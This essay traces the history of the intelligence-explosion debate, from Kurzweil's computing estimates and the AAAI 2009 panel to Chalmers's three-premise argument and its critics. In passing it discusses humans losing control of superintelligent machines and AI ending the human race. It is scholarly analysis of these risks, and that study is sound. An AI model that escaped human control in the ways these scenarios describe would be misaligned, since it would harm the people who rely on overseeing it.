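Kurzweil began by estimating the computing power of a brain. In the 2001 essay he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much in about 2023. *The Singularity Is Near* rounds the figure to 10¹⁶. Multiplying that by ten billion people, a generous count, gives 10²⁶ for the whole human race.

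Kurzweil projected that in the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would add 10³⁵ calculations per second of capacity each year, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He therefore set the singularity at 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by then people will have multiplied their intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines. Eden distinguishes this human scenario from the machine one.

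Kurzweil's forecast is not very sensitive to errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power. If he had underestimated it a thousandfold, the hardware would need ten more doublings, a delay of ten years at one doubling a year. But the precise date of 2045 depends as much on his choice of threshold as on any data, since the curve does not change that year. By his own figures, each year's new computing would match all human brains in the early 2030s, but he decided that this was not yet a profound enough change to count. He set the threshold at a billion times all human brains, and a threshold of a million times would have made the date several years earlier.

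The larger gap is between computing power and intelligence. Walsh, adapting an example from Vinge, writes that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2008 that processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Kurzweil knew that machine intelligence would need software too. He expected brain scans to be detailed enough by the late 2020s for engineers to copy the brain's methods, and predicted that by 2029 a machine would be able to do whatever a person can.

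Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves objected in 2011 that progress in understanding slows as understanding deepens, because each step demands more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this the "complexity brake". Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be simpler than the brain. He argued in his book that the human genome holds about 800 million bytes, which a computer can compress to between 30 and 100 million by removing repetition. That limits how much information the design contains, but it doesn't show that the design is easy to find or read. A genome also produces a working brain only inside a living cell and after years of experience.

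Later events supported a different part of Kurzweil's case, since computing power mattered more than most of his critics had allowed. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a talk about why opinion in the field had changed, the computer scientist Bart Selman pointed out that the neural networks that had begun to see and hear used ideas from the mid-1980s. They had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Many researchers had given up on them, and nobody in the field had predicted the advance. However, engineers had not reached these results by scanning brains. Kurzweil's predictions for specific dates have a mixed record, which he scores much more generously than outside assessors do.

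### Summits, mailing lists and the charge of religion

Researchers had few occasions to test these arguments in their own journals because the discussion took place elsewhere. In 2000, Yudkowsky and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Enthusiasts debated on mailing lists such as that of the Extropians, who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. When an outline of Kurzweil's book appeared online in February 2001, J. R. Molloy (2001) copied the whole text to the list in case it disappeared from the web. Another member had called it "a pretty good essay".

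From 2006 the Institute ran an annual Singularity Summit, founded with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, it drew over 800 attendees and about 25 speakers a year. Sceptics such as Norvig also spoke there. But talks and popular books do not have to pass peer review. Eden and his colleagues, who invited researchers to a conference track on the singularity in Barcelona in July 2009, concluded that its merits had not yet been properly debated. Eden adds that it was still unclear what the arguments under attack were. By his account, their 2013 volume was the first peer-reviewed collection on superintelligence.

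Kurzweil's interest in living forever added to the criticism. In 2004 he and the physician Terry Grossman had published a health guide, *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, the year he predicted for the singularity. Critics spoke of "the rapture of the nerds", after the belief of some Christians that God will lift the faithful into heaven. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), made the same comparison in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), saying, "Technologists are replacing religion." Some scholars of religion mean the comparison literally. Geraci and Robinson (2019) argue that engineers who promise immortal minds uploaded into machines are doing religious work.

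The comparison is a reason to check forecasts for wishful thinking, especially when the predicted date comes just in time for the forecaster to escape death. It is not evidence about whether machines can design better machines. Good's argument does not mention immortality, and Vinge expected the human era to end. Walsh still thinks mainstream AI researchers debated the singularity so little partly because it was linked with life extension and many of its proponents were outsiders. He regrets that this distracted them from a question he considers important.

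A few insiders kept an open mind. In *What about the Singularity?* (2006), the AI professor Benjamin Kuipers wrote that people might look back in 2050 and laugh, as they laugh at the Los Alamos scientists who feared the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but he added "perhaps not."

### Hofstadter's complaint and the *IEEE Spectrum* issue

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, disliked the idea but, unusually, still wanted scientists to examine it. In 2000 he organised a public symposium at Stanford on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100, with Kurzweil and Moravec among the speakers. In an interview some years later he compared their books to good food blended with dog excrement. He said it was very hard to separate the good ideas from the rubbish because the two men were not stupid.

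Hofstadter also spoke at the Stanford Summit. According to the blog post *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, he was sceptical of the short timescales, the upward-bending curves and the promise of immortality, and thought that such claims made the speakers less credible. But he was troubled that mainstream scientists neither took the core ideas seriously nor produced serious arguments against them. In a 2008 interview quoted in Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*, he said that he preferred a world where computers were "still very very stupid", and that Kurzweil's future would mean the end of human life. He thought at the time that this future was far off, but had abandoned that view by the time of *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023).

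In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, devoted a special issue to the singularity. Its lead article, *Waiting for the Rapture*, called the debate "too rarely a real argument" and too fixated on avoiding death. The editors therefore looked for contributors who, with a few exceptions, had not already taken a side.

Their answers, the last of which was Vinge's, differed widely. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were confident that machines would one day be conscious, but doubted that anyone alive at the time would be able to upload their mind. In *The Consciousness Conundrum*, the science writer John Horgan (2008) admitted that at 54 he would love to believe in the singularity, but thought that neuroscientists understood far too little about the brain. Robin Hanson described an economy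 that machines would transform beyond recognition. Nordmann saw "sloppy reasoning" and wishful thinking, and blamed them partly on large collaborations in which experts have to take one another's claims on trust.

IEEE Spectrum treated the conscious machine as central to every version of the singularity. Consciousness does matter to Kurzweil's hope of survival, since an upload without it would be no use to the person who wanted to live on. But Good's argument requires only that a machine be good at designing machines. Much of the issue's best-informed criticism was therefore about minds and brains, and barely addressed the intelligence explosion.

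### The AAAI panel

The first official response came from AAAI, the main professional society for AI researchers. Horvitz commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008. He told the *Times* that the society would eventually have had to make some statement, "given the rising voice of the technorati" and of people who feared intelligent machines. AAAI's published terms of reference for the panel cite Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity. The panel's task was to consider how likely machines were to reach or surpass human abilities, and whether people might lose control of them.

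Horvitz and Selman chaired the panel, which had 25 members including themselves. The other members included Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz, Thomas Dietterich, Peter Stone, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, and David Waltz, one of the few scientists to have published a forecast of human-level machines in the quiet years after 1970. The panel could speak for the field with authority, but none of its members had made a career of defending the view under review. Kurzweil, Vinge and Yudkowsky did not take part.

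The members worked in three groups. David McAllester led the group on the pace of progress, public concerns and control, Milind Tambe led the one on nearer-term disruptive advances, and Waltz led the one on ethics and law. After several months of e-mails and telephone calls, most of them met for two days in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The location recalled a 1975 meeting there at which biologists had agreed on rules for splicing genes. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, limited the comparison, noting that the biologists had faced sudden advances and had halted some of their own experiments, while AI researchers were openly disappointed at how slowly their field was moving. In July six members presented the panel's main points at IJCAI, the field's international conference, and the chairs published an interim report in August.

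The report's only judgement on the central claim is one sentence recording "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", about a coming singularity, and about any large-scale loss of control. It does not name an assumption in Good's argument that the members rejected, give a probability, or describe what evidence would change their minds. The group nevertheless recommended telling the public that these radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

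The panel also recommended research into better methods for understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some members also wanted work to define "intelligence explosion" more precisely and distinguish different kinds, which would help show how likely each was. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to reassure the public. If researchers still had to define the event before they could estimate its probability, the panel's confidence that the probability was low came from its members' general experience of AI, not from an analysis of the claim. Such experience is useful evidence, especially about the near future, but it is weaker evidence about a process that nobody has observed.

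The word "overall" also allowed for some disagreement. McAllester, who had led the group on this subject, told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that a singularity would definitely come, possibly within a couple of decades. Fortnow reported the conversation in July 2009 in a blog post also titled *The Singularity*. McAllester expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became useful. Later, a computer would improve itself, and the improved version would do the same, in what he called "the AI chain reaction". Fortnow disagreed, arguing that people think in ways that no computer can.

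Most of the panel's proposals concerned nearer-term problems. The members wanted research on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning, and on smooth transfers of control between machines and people. They warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malicious software that could learn about its victims over long periods and then act in secret. They asked who would be liable when an autonomous system caused unforeseen harm. The New York Times reported that Mitchell had arrived thinking Kurzweil's predictions were far from accurate, and that the meeting made him want to speak out about the vast amounts of personal data that companies collect.

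Selman later recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. The warnings, he said, came from outside AI and seemed too alarmist. The report was still titled *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012) when Eden and his colleagues reprinted it in their volume. Horvitz felt that one panel could not deal with so many questions, and in 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host a study that would report every five years for a century. In its founding memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he included the intelligence explosion among the topics and argued that researchers should address anxieties about losing control of AI even if those anxieties prove unwarranted.

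## 2009 to 2013: philosophers take up the argument

The AAAI panel reported its scepticism without saying which step of Good's argument its members rejected. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, set out the steps so that a sceptic would have to say which one was wrong. He spoke about the argument at the 2009 Singularity Summit and the next year published a 59-page article, *The Singularity*, in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He used "singularity" to mean only an intelligence explosion, whether or not anyone could predict what came after it.

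Chalmers had been interested in the idea since the early 1990s, when he was a graduate student in Hofstadter's laboratory. He found that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had ignored it, with a few exceptions. Good was an eminent academic, but few people appreciated his article at the time. Later discussion took place mostly outside universities, and Chalmers guessed that academics were put off because it seemed speculative. This can't be the whole explanation for philosophers, who often discuss stranger things, such as the zombies Chalmers was known for arguing about, which are physically identical to people but have no consciousness.

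David Chalmers thought the neglect of the singularity was a shame, partly for practical reasons. An intelligence explosion might end disease and poverty, or it might end the human race, so even a small chance of one deserves thought. In a later article he suggested that if the chance over the next century is even 1%, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. He also thought the subject would give new urgency to old questions about what intelligence is, what is valuable, and whether a person could survive a transfer to a computer. He hoped a formal argument would show opponents exactly what they had to deny and what would follow from denying it, though he did not expect to prove that an explosion would happen.

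### From AI to AI++

Chalmers defines three levels. *AI* is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. People will build AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon, absent defeaters.
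3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concluded that AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades, so someone could accept his conclusion and still think that Kurzweil's date was two hundred years too early. He guessed that human-level AI would probably arrive before 2100, though he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. He thought the main obstacle was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so he distrusted forecasts based on hardware. According to Selman, old neural networks began to work once they had enough data and computing power, which suggests that Chalmers underrated hardware.

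A *defeater* is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, such as people losing interest in building AI+ or governments forbidding it. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely reason a singularity would not happen, but he doubted that a ban could last indefinitely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the US government would not try to stop the research, because a foreign power might then get there first.

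Chalmers offers two arguments for Premise 1, the *equivalence premise*. His emulation argument is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves. The result would be AI. His evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

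Philosophers had been arguing against machine intelligence for decades, but Chalmers could set most of their objections aside because he claimed so little. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he still regards the brain as a mechanical system, so engineers might build the same processes into a machine that is not an ordinary computer. The philosopher John Searle argues that a program could behave just like a person without understanding anything. Chalmers replied that for this argument he measured intelligence by behaviour alone, since a machine that merely acted superintelligent would transform the world just as much. The remaining objection was that a non-physical mind steers the brain in ways that nothing artificial could copy. Chalmers saw little evidence for this but did not think the question was settled.

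The evolutionary argument proved weaker. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligent beings will always find that evolution has produced intelligence on their planet, even if this happens on only one planet in a trillion. Our existence therefore shows little about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Intelligence that evolved separately, as in octopuses, is better evidence that intelligence evolves fairly easily. In his 2012 reply to critics, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers accepted that the evolutionary argument should be secondary to the argument from emulation.

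Premise 2, the *extension premise*, depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. People already create human-level intelligence by reproducing, but this method isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at it wouldn't make their children more intelligent. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because improving an emulation only makes it a more faithful copy. Machine learning looks more promising. If a learning algorithm produced a machine as intelligent as an average person, engineers could improve the algorithm or train the machine for longer.

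This is a problem for the whole argument, because emulation is Chalmers's main support for premise 1 but does not by itself support premise 2. He therefore adds that emulated brains, perhaps running on faster hardware, would help researchers find an extendible method. That is plausible, but it is another prediction about how research will go. The problem disappears if the first AI comes from machine learning, which he also considers possible. Even then, premise 2 involves a larger step than it seems to, from the intelligence of an average person to beyond that of the most intelligent person.

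### The proportionality thesis

Premise 3, the *amplification premise*, is Good's intelligence explosion with the missing assumption added. The first AI+ system, AI₁, is more intelligent than its creator, AI₀, by some amount δ. AI₁ then creates AI₂, which is more intelligent than AI₁ by at least δ, and so on. Because no step is smaller than δ, the steps eventually add up to any level of intelligence, including AI++.

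The steps keep their size only if increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*. Under this thesis, if one designer is 10% more intelligent than another, the best system it can design is also at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other can design. At 10% per generation, the forty-ninth generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then to 2.5%, and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

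Chalmers called such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but still found the thesis fairly plausible because small differences between designers seem to lead to large differences in what they design. Turing was close to an average human on a scale from mice to superintelligence, yet he designed a computer and the average human designed nothing important. The example shows that a small advantage can matter enormously at the right moment, but Turing also had a mathematical education and other people's work to build on, and his computer was no more intelligent than he was. This one success is poor evidence that each of the next fifty designers would gain as much as the one before.

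Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. A critic therefore has to argue that growth would stop early, not just that all growth stops eventually. The philosopher David Thorstad later made this argument against him.

Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a *speed explosion*, in which machines think faster without thinking any better. Yudkowsky had given a short version of the idea in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and that computers as capable as human engineers take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The computers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

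A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. Machines might become a million times faster but no more intelligent than the average engineer, or each generation might be more intelligent than the last but take a century to design its successor. Chalmers also considers a combined case in which each generation is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. In theory, both speed and intelligence then become infinite within four years. But the forty-ninth generation would have to finish its design work in about a fifth of a millionth of a second, so physical limits would interfere long before either became infinite. Chalmers accepts that such limits exist but thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near them.

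Speed also gives him a fallback argument if the proportionality thesis fails. In his 2012 reply, he imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Such a being would be far beyond us even if its methods of thinking were no better than ours. The argument works for mathematics and perhaps for programming. The Manhattan Project is a weaker example, because it spent much of its time producing uranium and plutonium, which faster thinking could not have done in a second.

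### Whether intelligence has a scale

Saying that one system is 10% more intelligent than another makes sense only if intelligence can be measured on a suitable scale. IQ tests do not provide one, because they rank people against each other. A score of 150 does not mean one and a half times as much intelligence as a score of 100. Chalmers admits that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some other measure. For example, the series 1, 10, 100, 1,000 grows tenfold at every step, but its logarithms, 0, 1, 2, 3, rise by only one each time. Both series could describe the same machines, and arithmetic can't show which scale is right. Chalmers therefore requires a measure close enough to our ordinary idea of intelligence that a high score would mean intelligence far beyond ours.

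He also restates the argument without using the word "intelligence" at all. This version needs a capacity *G*, such as programming ability, that amplifies itself:

- We can create a system that has more of *G* than we do. Let *r* be the ratio of its *G* to ours.
- If one system has *r* times as much *G* as another, then the best system it can create has at least *r* times as much *G* as the best the other can create.

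Our first system therefore has *r* times our *G*, the best system it can create has at least *r*² times our *G*, and the *n*th generation has at least *rⁿ* times our *G*. Chalmers then adds a capacity *H* that people care about, such as the ability to do science, and assumes that a large enough increase in *G* will always increase *H*.

This version replaces a vague question with two more definite ones: whether better programs write still better programs, and whether better programming brings better science. The answers could differ from one capacity to another, so programming ability might explode while wisdom hardly changed. Chalmers thinks programming ability is more plausibly linked to scientific ability than to happiness, though a good designer might still be able to create happy systems.

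The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in New York in 2009 and was not persuaded. He complained that Chalmers never defined AI, AI+ or AI++, that *G* was just as mysterious, and that "absent defeaters" reduced the argument to saying that something will happen unless something prevents it. Chalmers answers part of this criticism in the published article. He defines the three levels by comparison with people and mice, though he deliberately leaves "intelligence" open. He also counts something as a defeater only if it stops machines from using capacities they have. If returns diminish and improvement dies away because the machines lack the capacity to go further, there is no defeater and premise 3 is false.

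Pigliucci still had a point about borderline cases. Chalmers concedes in a footnote that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there. If progress stalled because chips became too expensive, a supporter and a sceptic could agree about every fact and still disagree about whether a defeater had intervened or the argument had failed.

### What logic can settle and what it cannot

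Much of the earlier debate had been about dates. Premises 2 and 3 are only about what would happen if a certain kind of machine existed, so a missed date does not refute them. Similarly, "If the dam breaks, the valley will flood" can be true even though the dam has held for a century. Until AI+ exists, evidence about premise 3 has to be indirect, such as how quickly existing research fields run out of easy discoveries.

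No intelligence explosion has ever happened, so nobody can count how often clever machines lead to one. Breaking the prediction into steps helps because people have some experience with the steps, such as improving a program that already works. It also makes overconfidence easier to notice. Someone who gives each of the three premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion only 51%. If they also see a 30% chance that some defeater will permanently prevent the explosion, that falls to 36%. This is still far too high to ignore, but well below the certainty Good expressed with the word "unquestionably".

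At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience parodied Good's argument by applying it to teaching, and Chalmers's reply includes a version of this. The parody defines a superteacher as someone whom we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Schools have trained teachers for a long time without one, which shows that the form of Good's argument doesn't guarantee its conclusion. The proportionality thesis probably fails in teaching, because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who teach 10% better, and because human brains can absorb only so much. Supporters of an intelligence explosion can reply that machine designers face no such fixed limit, since they can change the machine. The parody doesn't settle whether that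 difference is enough to produce an explosion.

All three of Chalmers's premises are empirical, even though he presents them as a philosophical argument. Premise 1 concerns what neuroscientists and engineers will manage to build over a few centuries. Premise 2 depends on which method of building AI succeeds. Premise 3 depends on the returns to research effort in designing intelligent machines. Philosophers can clarify the terms, check that the conclusion follows, and show that some popular objections do not count against any premise, but they cannot work out by reflection alone how much a better designer improves the next design.

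### The symposium of 2012

Uziel Awret edited the journal's special issues on the article. Awret and Chalmers agreed on the project at a party after a 2010 conference on consciousness in Tucson, Arizona. Awret writes in *Introduction* (2012) that they wanted responses from philosophers, AI researchers, biologists, science-fiction writers and others. There were 26 responses. By Chalmers's count, four wholeheartedly endorsed a singularity as likely, about eleven leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were wholly sceptical.

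Eight of the contributors were AI researchers, counting Kurzweil, as Chalmers does. Six of them were on the favourable side, unlike the AAAI panel three years earlier. The difference is weak evidence that opinion in the field had changed, because people who volunteer to write about a singularity are more likely than their colleagues to take it seriously.

Drew McDermott, one of the two sceptical AI researchers, had warned of an AI winter in 1984. He objected that improvements can go on for ever and still approach a limit, if each is exponentially smaller than the one before. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, because each new system must be more intelligent than the last by at least δ. This is correct, but it leaves open whether any human or machine will be able to build a next system that meets the definition.

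McDermott also argued that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that he needed extendibility only for the short step from AI to AI+, after which he expected more intelligent systems to find new methods rather than extend the old one. McDermott had granted that the lowest level of intelligence capable of building a civilisation was unlikely to be the highest level possible. Chalmers thought it would be just as surprising if it were close to the highest, since evolution has explored so little of the space of possible programs. That is a good reason to expect that intelligence above the human level is possible, but it leaves open how hard it would be to reach.

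Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, on which he thought his argument might largely depend. According to Awret, one of them, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, did argue that gains in intelligence might bring diminishing returns in the capacity to design. Chalmers responded instead to two of Aleksander's other claims, that human-level AI is far off and that building something more intelligent than ourselves would require complete knowledge of our own minds. He answered that a delay of decades does not matter to an argument about centuries, and that machine learning can succeed without anyone fully understanding human thought.

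The philosopher Daniel Dennett's commentary was mostly about consciousness. Chalmers found only one concrete objection to the argument in it, that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. He replied that such a measure would still capture something people care about, so an explosion in what it measures would matter. Dennett also thought our dependence on the internet was a more urgent worry, and McDermott thought the same of environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. They may have been right about which dangers are more urgent, but that is not an objection to any of the argument's premises.

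Jesse Prinz, another philosopher, used Bostrom's *simulation argument*. If superintelligent beings ever exist, they may run so many simulated worlds that most minds like ours are in one of them. Prinz inferred that if a singularity is likely, it has probably already happened and we are living in a simulation, whose creators would probably destroy us before we could threaten them. Chalmers answered that the creators would probably leave most simulations unwatched, as scientists do now, and so would have little to fear from us. He added that even if Prinz was right, being destroyed by one's creators is a defeater, and his own conclusion holds only in the absence of defeaters. Someone can therefore accept that conclusion and still be certain that there will never be a singularity.

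Selmer Bringsjord, who works on logic and AI, tried to refute the argument with the theory of computation. Mathematicians can describe machines that could solve problems no ordinary computer can. Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers can never create such machines, so AI that starts with ordinary computers will never reach AI++, or superintelligence. Chalmers replied that superintelligence does not require such machines. If human minds are equivalent to ordinary computers, then so are the minds of mice. The difference between a mouse and Einstein then lies within the class of ordinary computers, and nothing in the theory of computation puts Einstein at the top of that class. Bringsjord also held that humans themselves belong to the more powerful class. In that case, Chalmers said, nature must contain processes that make this possible, and engineers might learn to use them too.

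Robin Hanson made the unusual complaint that the conclusion was too weak to be significant, since human intelligence was already growing. Average IQ scores, for instance, had been rising by about three points a decade. Chalmers replied that at that rate people would gain about 90 points in three centuries. That might bring them to AI+, but the gain would be far smaller than the gap between a mouse and a person.

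### What would explode

Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) analyzed most closely what "explosion" could mean. Hutter, an AI researcher at the Australian National University, agreed with nearly all of Chalmers's arguments and was sympathetic to the idea of a singularity. But he thought that Chalmers had cleverly avoided defining intelligence, and that without a definition nobody could say what a society of extremely intelligent beings would be like.

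Hutter imagines a society of software minds running on computers that keep getting faster. If the minds and their virtual surroundings all speed up equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside see the activity become too fast to follow, and may eventually be unable to tell it from random noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random to anyone who can't decode it. Computing speed would have exploded, but neither group would have observed an explosion of intelligence. Chalmers thought this less likely in practice, because some processes would not speed up, which would give the inhabitants something to compare themselves with, and because the effects would probably spill over into the outside world.

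Hutter and his colleague Shane Legg had earlier defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version scores each agent from 0 to 1 by averaging its expected performance over all the environments it might face, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly, has the highest score. Intelligence has an upper limit on this scale, which at first sight makes an unlimited explosion impossible.

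Hutter uses chess to show that the same progress can appear to level off or explode, depending on the scale used to measure it. There is a perfect way to play chess, although no computer can work it out in full. Suppose perfect play scores 1 and programs improve steadily, scoring 0.9, then 0.99, then 0.999. These scores level off towards 1. If the same programs are measured by 1/(1 − *I*), where *I* is the original score, they score 10, 100 and 1,000, and the score goes to infinity as play approaches perfection. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess, since a program that scores 0.999 is only slightly better than one that scores 0.99. He allows that in a society of competitors a tiny advantage might still decide who survives.

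A ceiling on intelligence would not be much comfort if people were far below it. Hutter doubts that we are close to it but admits that he can't rule it out, and his formula does not settle the matter. The formula relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce a given result, which Eden describes as hard if not impossible to establish. Eden added in 2016 that nobody had yet tested the measure empirically. For practical purposes, it is therefore safer to describe an explosion by what machines can do, such as how long they take to design a better chip, than by an intelligence score, because changing the scale does not change what they can do.

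### Rebuttals in print and the charge of faith

Eden and his fellow editors took a different approach from the symposium's in their 2013 volume *Singularity Hypotheses*. They invited experts with opposing views to address one another, then asked known critics of each essay for a short rebuttal to print after it. In their publicity for the book, headed *The Singularity Hypothesis*, they began with the concern that the large number of speculative forecasts had cast doubt on the subject's scientific rigour.

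The last part of the book was for sceptics. According to the list of contents, Vinge and the AI researcher Itamar Arel replied to the AAAI panel's report. Theodore Modis, the physicist who expected the pace of change to slow, contributed "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen", and both Vinge and Kurzweil answered him. Yudkowsky replied to "The Slowdown Hypothesis", by Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti. The list shows no reply to at least one essay elsewhere in the book, by the philosopher David Roden. Printing replies alongside essays made it harder to misrepresent an opposing view, because someone who held it might respond in the same book.

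Two of the sceptical essays compared belief in the singularity with religious faith. In one, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello asked what would justify believing in any event that is momentous, unseen and distant in time, taking Christian miracles as their model. A believer might deduce the event from premises that are certain, or might have strong observational evidence for it. The three found neither for the singularity. They pointed out that even Chalmers's premise 1 is uncertain, since human minds might be more powerful than any ordinary computer. Without ruling out the singularity, they concluded that believers in it are *fideists*, people who rest their belief on faith instead of argument.

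This standard is too strict for almost any claim about future technology. No one can deduce from premises that are certain that engineers will ever build a working fusion power plant, and no one has observed one, but an investor who gives it a 60% chance is not acting on faith. Vinge made a similar point in his reply, writing that pure deduction is of little use outside mathematics and that planners have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of which one is coming true. The charge fits people who are certain of a singularity, but Chalmers claimed only that human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100 and that the rest deserved to be taken seriously.

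The philosopher Diane Proudfoot wrote the other essay, "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?" She discusses the hope of living on as software, and Kurzweil's and Moravec's visions of a universe whose matter has been turned into thinking machinery. Geraci and Robinson describe a closely related thesis, that Kurzweil's and Moravec's claims take their structure from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, such as the Book of Revelation. These comparisons are most convincing where a forecast promises salvation. Chalmers also discusses uploading, but separately from his emulation argument for premise 1. That argument requires only that a simulated brain behave intelligently, not that it be conscious or that anyone survive as a result.

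The charge that belief in the singularity rests on faith, like the jibe about the rapture of the nerds, concerns people's reasons for believing. Bad reasons don't make a belief false, but they do affect how much weight to give to believers' testimony. The confidence of many people is some evidence for a claim if they reached it independently by looking at the facts, but almost none if they were attracted by its promise. A reader who accepts the charge should therefore ignore the believers' enthusiasm and examine the premises. Of these, the proportionality thesis had by 2013 received the least scrutiny relative to its importance.

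## Why the forecasts resist test, and how arguments have been graded since 2012

Chalmers's premises are empirical, so observation could in principle support or refute them. Yet sixty years after Good's article, nobody had found a decisive test of an intelligence explosion. Part of the difficulty lies in the event itself, and forecasters could remove the rest by wording their claims better.

### Obstacles to a test

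Forecasters usually start from a *reference class*, the set of past cases from which they estimate the probability of a new one. An insurer estimating the risk of a house fire, for example, counts fires in similar houses. No intelligence explosion has ever happened, so forecasters have to choose a class, and their choice largely determines the estimate. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, discuss a model in which Robin Hanson groups the growth of the human brain, hunting, farming and industry into one series of revolutions and expects AI to bring the next. Williams starts from the rule that crazy things rarely happen, which gives any forecast of the fastest transformation in history a low initial probability. Hanson's class has only four members, and most of the crazy claims in Williams's class have nothing to do with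 machines. Better wording can't remove this obstacle, and forecasters can only work around it by predicting steps that do have precedents.

Researchers also have no agreed unit of intelligence. Eden notes that textbooks define AI by the problems that seem difficult but solvable at the time of writing, and the list keeps changing. In the 1970s most experts did not expect machines to play chess or the quiz game *Jeopardy!* competently any time soon, but machines later beat champions at both. Each time, critics could reply that the new ability was a narrow application of old technology. Eden therefore lists as an open question whether anyone can prove that AI systems are becoming more intelligent.

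A forecaster can avoid the problem by naming a task, such as winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. But forecasts of an intelligence explosion are about how fast AI will improve, and a list of tasks does not measure that. Someone would still have to judge whether going from chess to the Olympiad was a larger step than going from the Olympiad to settling the Riemann hypothesis.

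Vague dates are much easier to fix. According to an article that Muehlhauser found, John McCarthy said in 1977 that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years", so nobody can prove him wrong before 2477. Good gave precise dates but kept moving them, which is not a fault if the forecaster counts each missed date as a miss.

Even a forecast with a firm date can be hard to test if its wording is loose. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted an "Omega point" in 2040, but readers have to study his paper to learn what would count as one. The blogger jessicata collected many dated forecasts in *2025 in AI predictions*, and a commenter objected to one that compares AI with Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. That forecast claims only that AI will be able to do tasks that would take a laureate hours or days, but it sounds like a promise of prize-winning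 discoveries, which take years.

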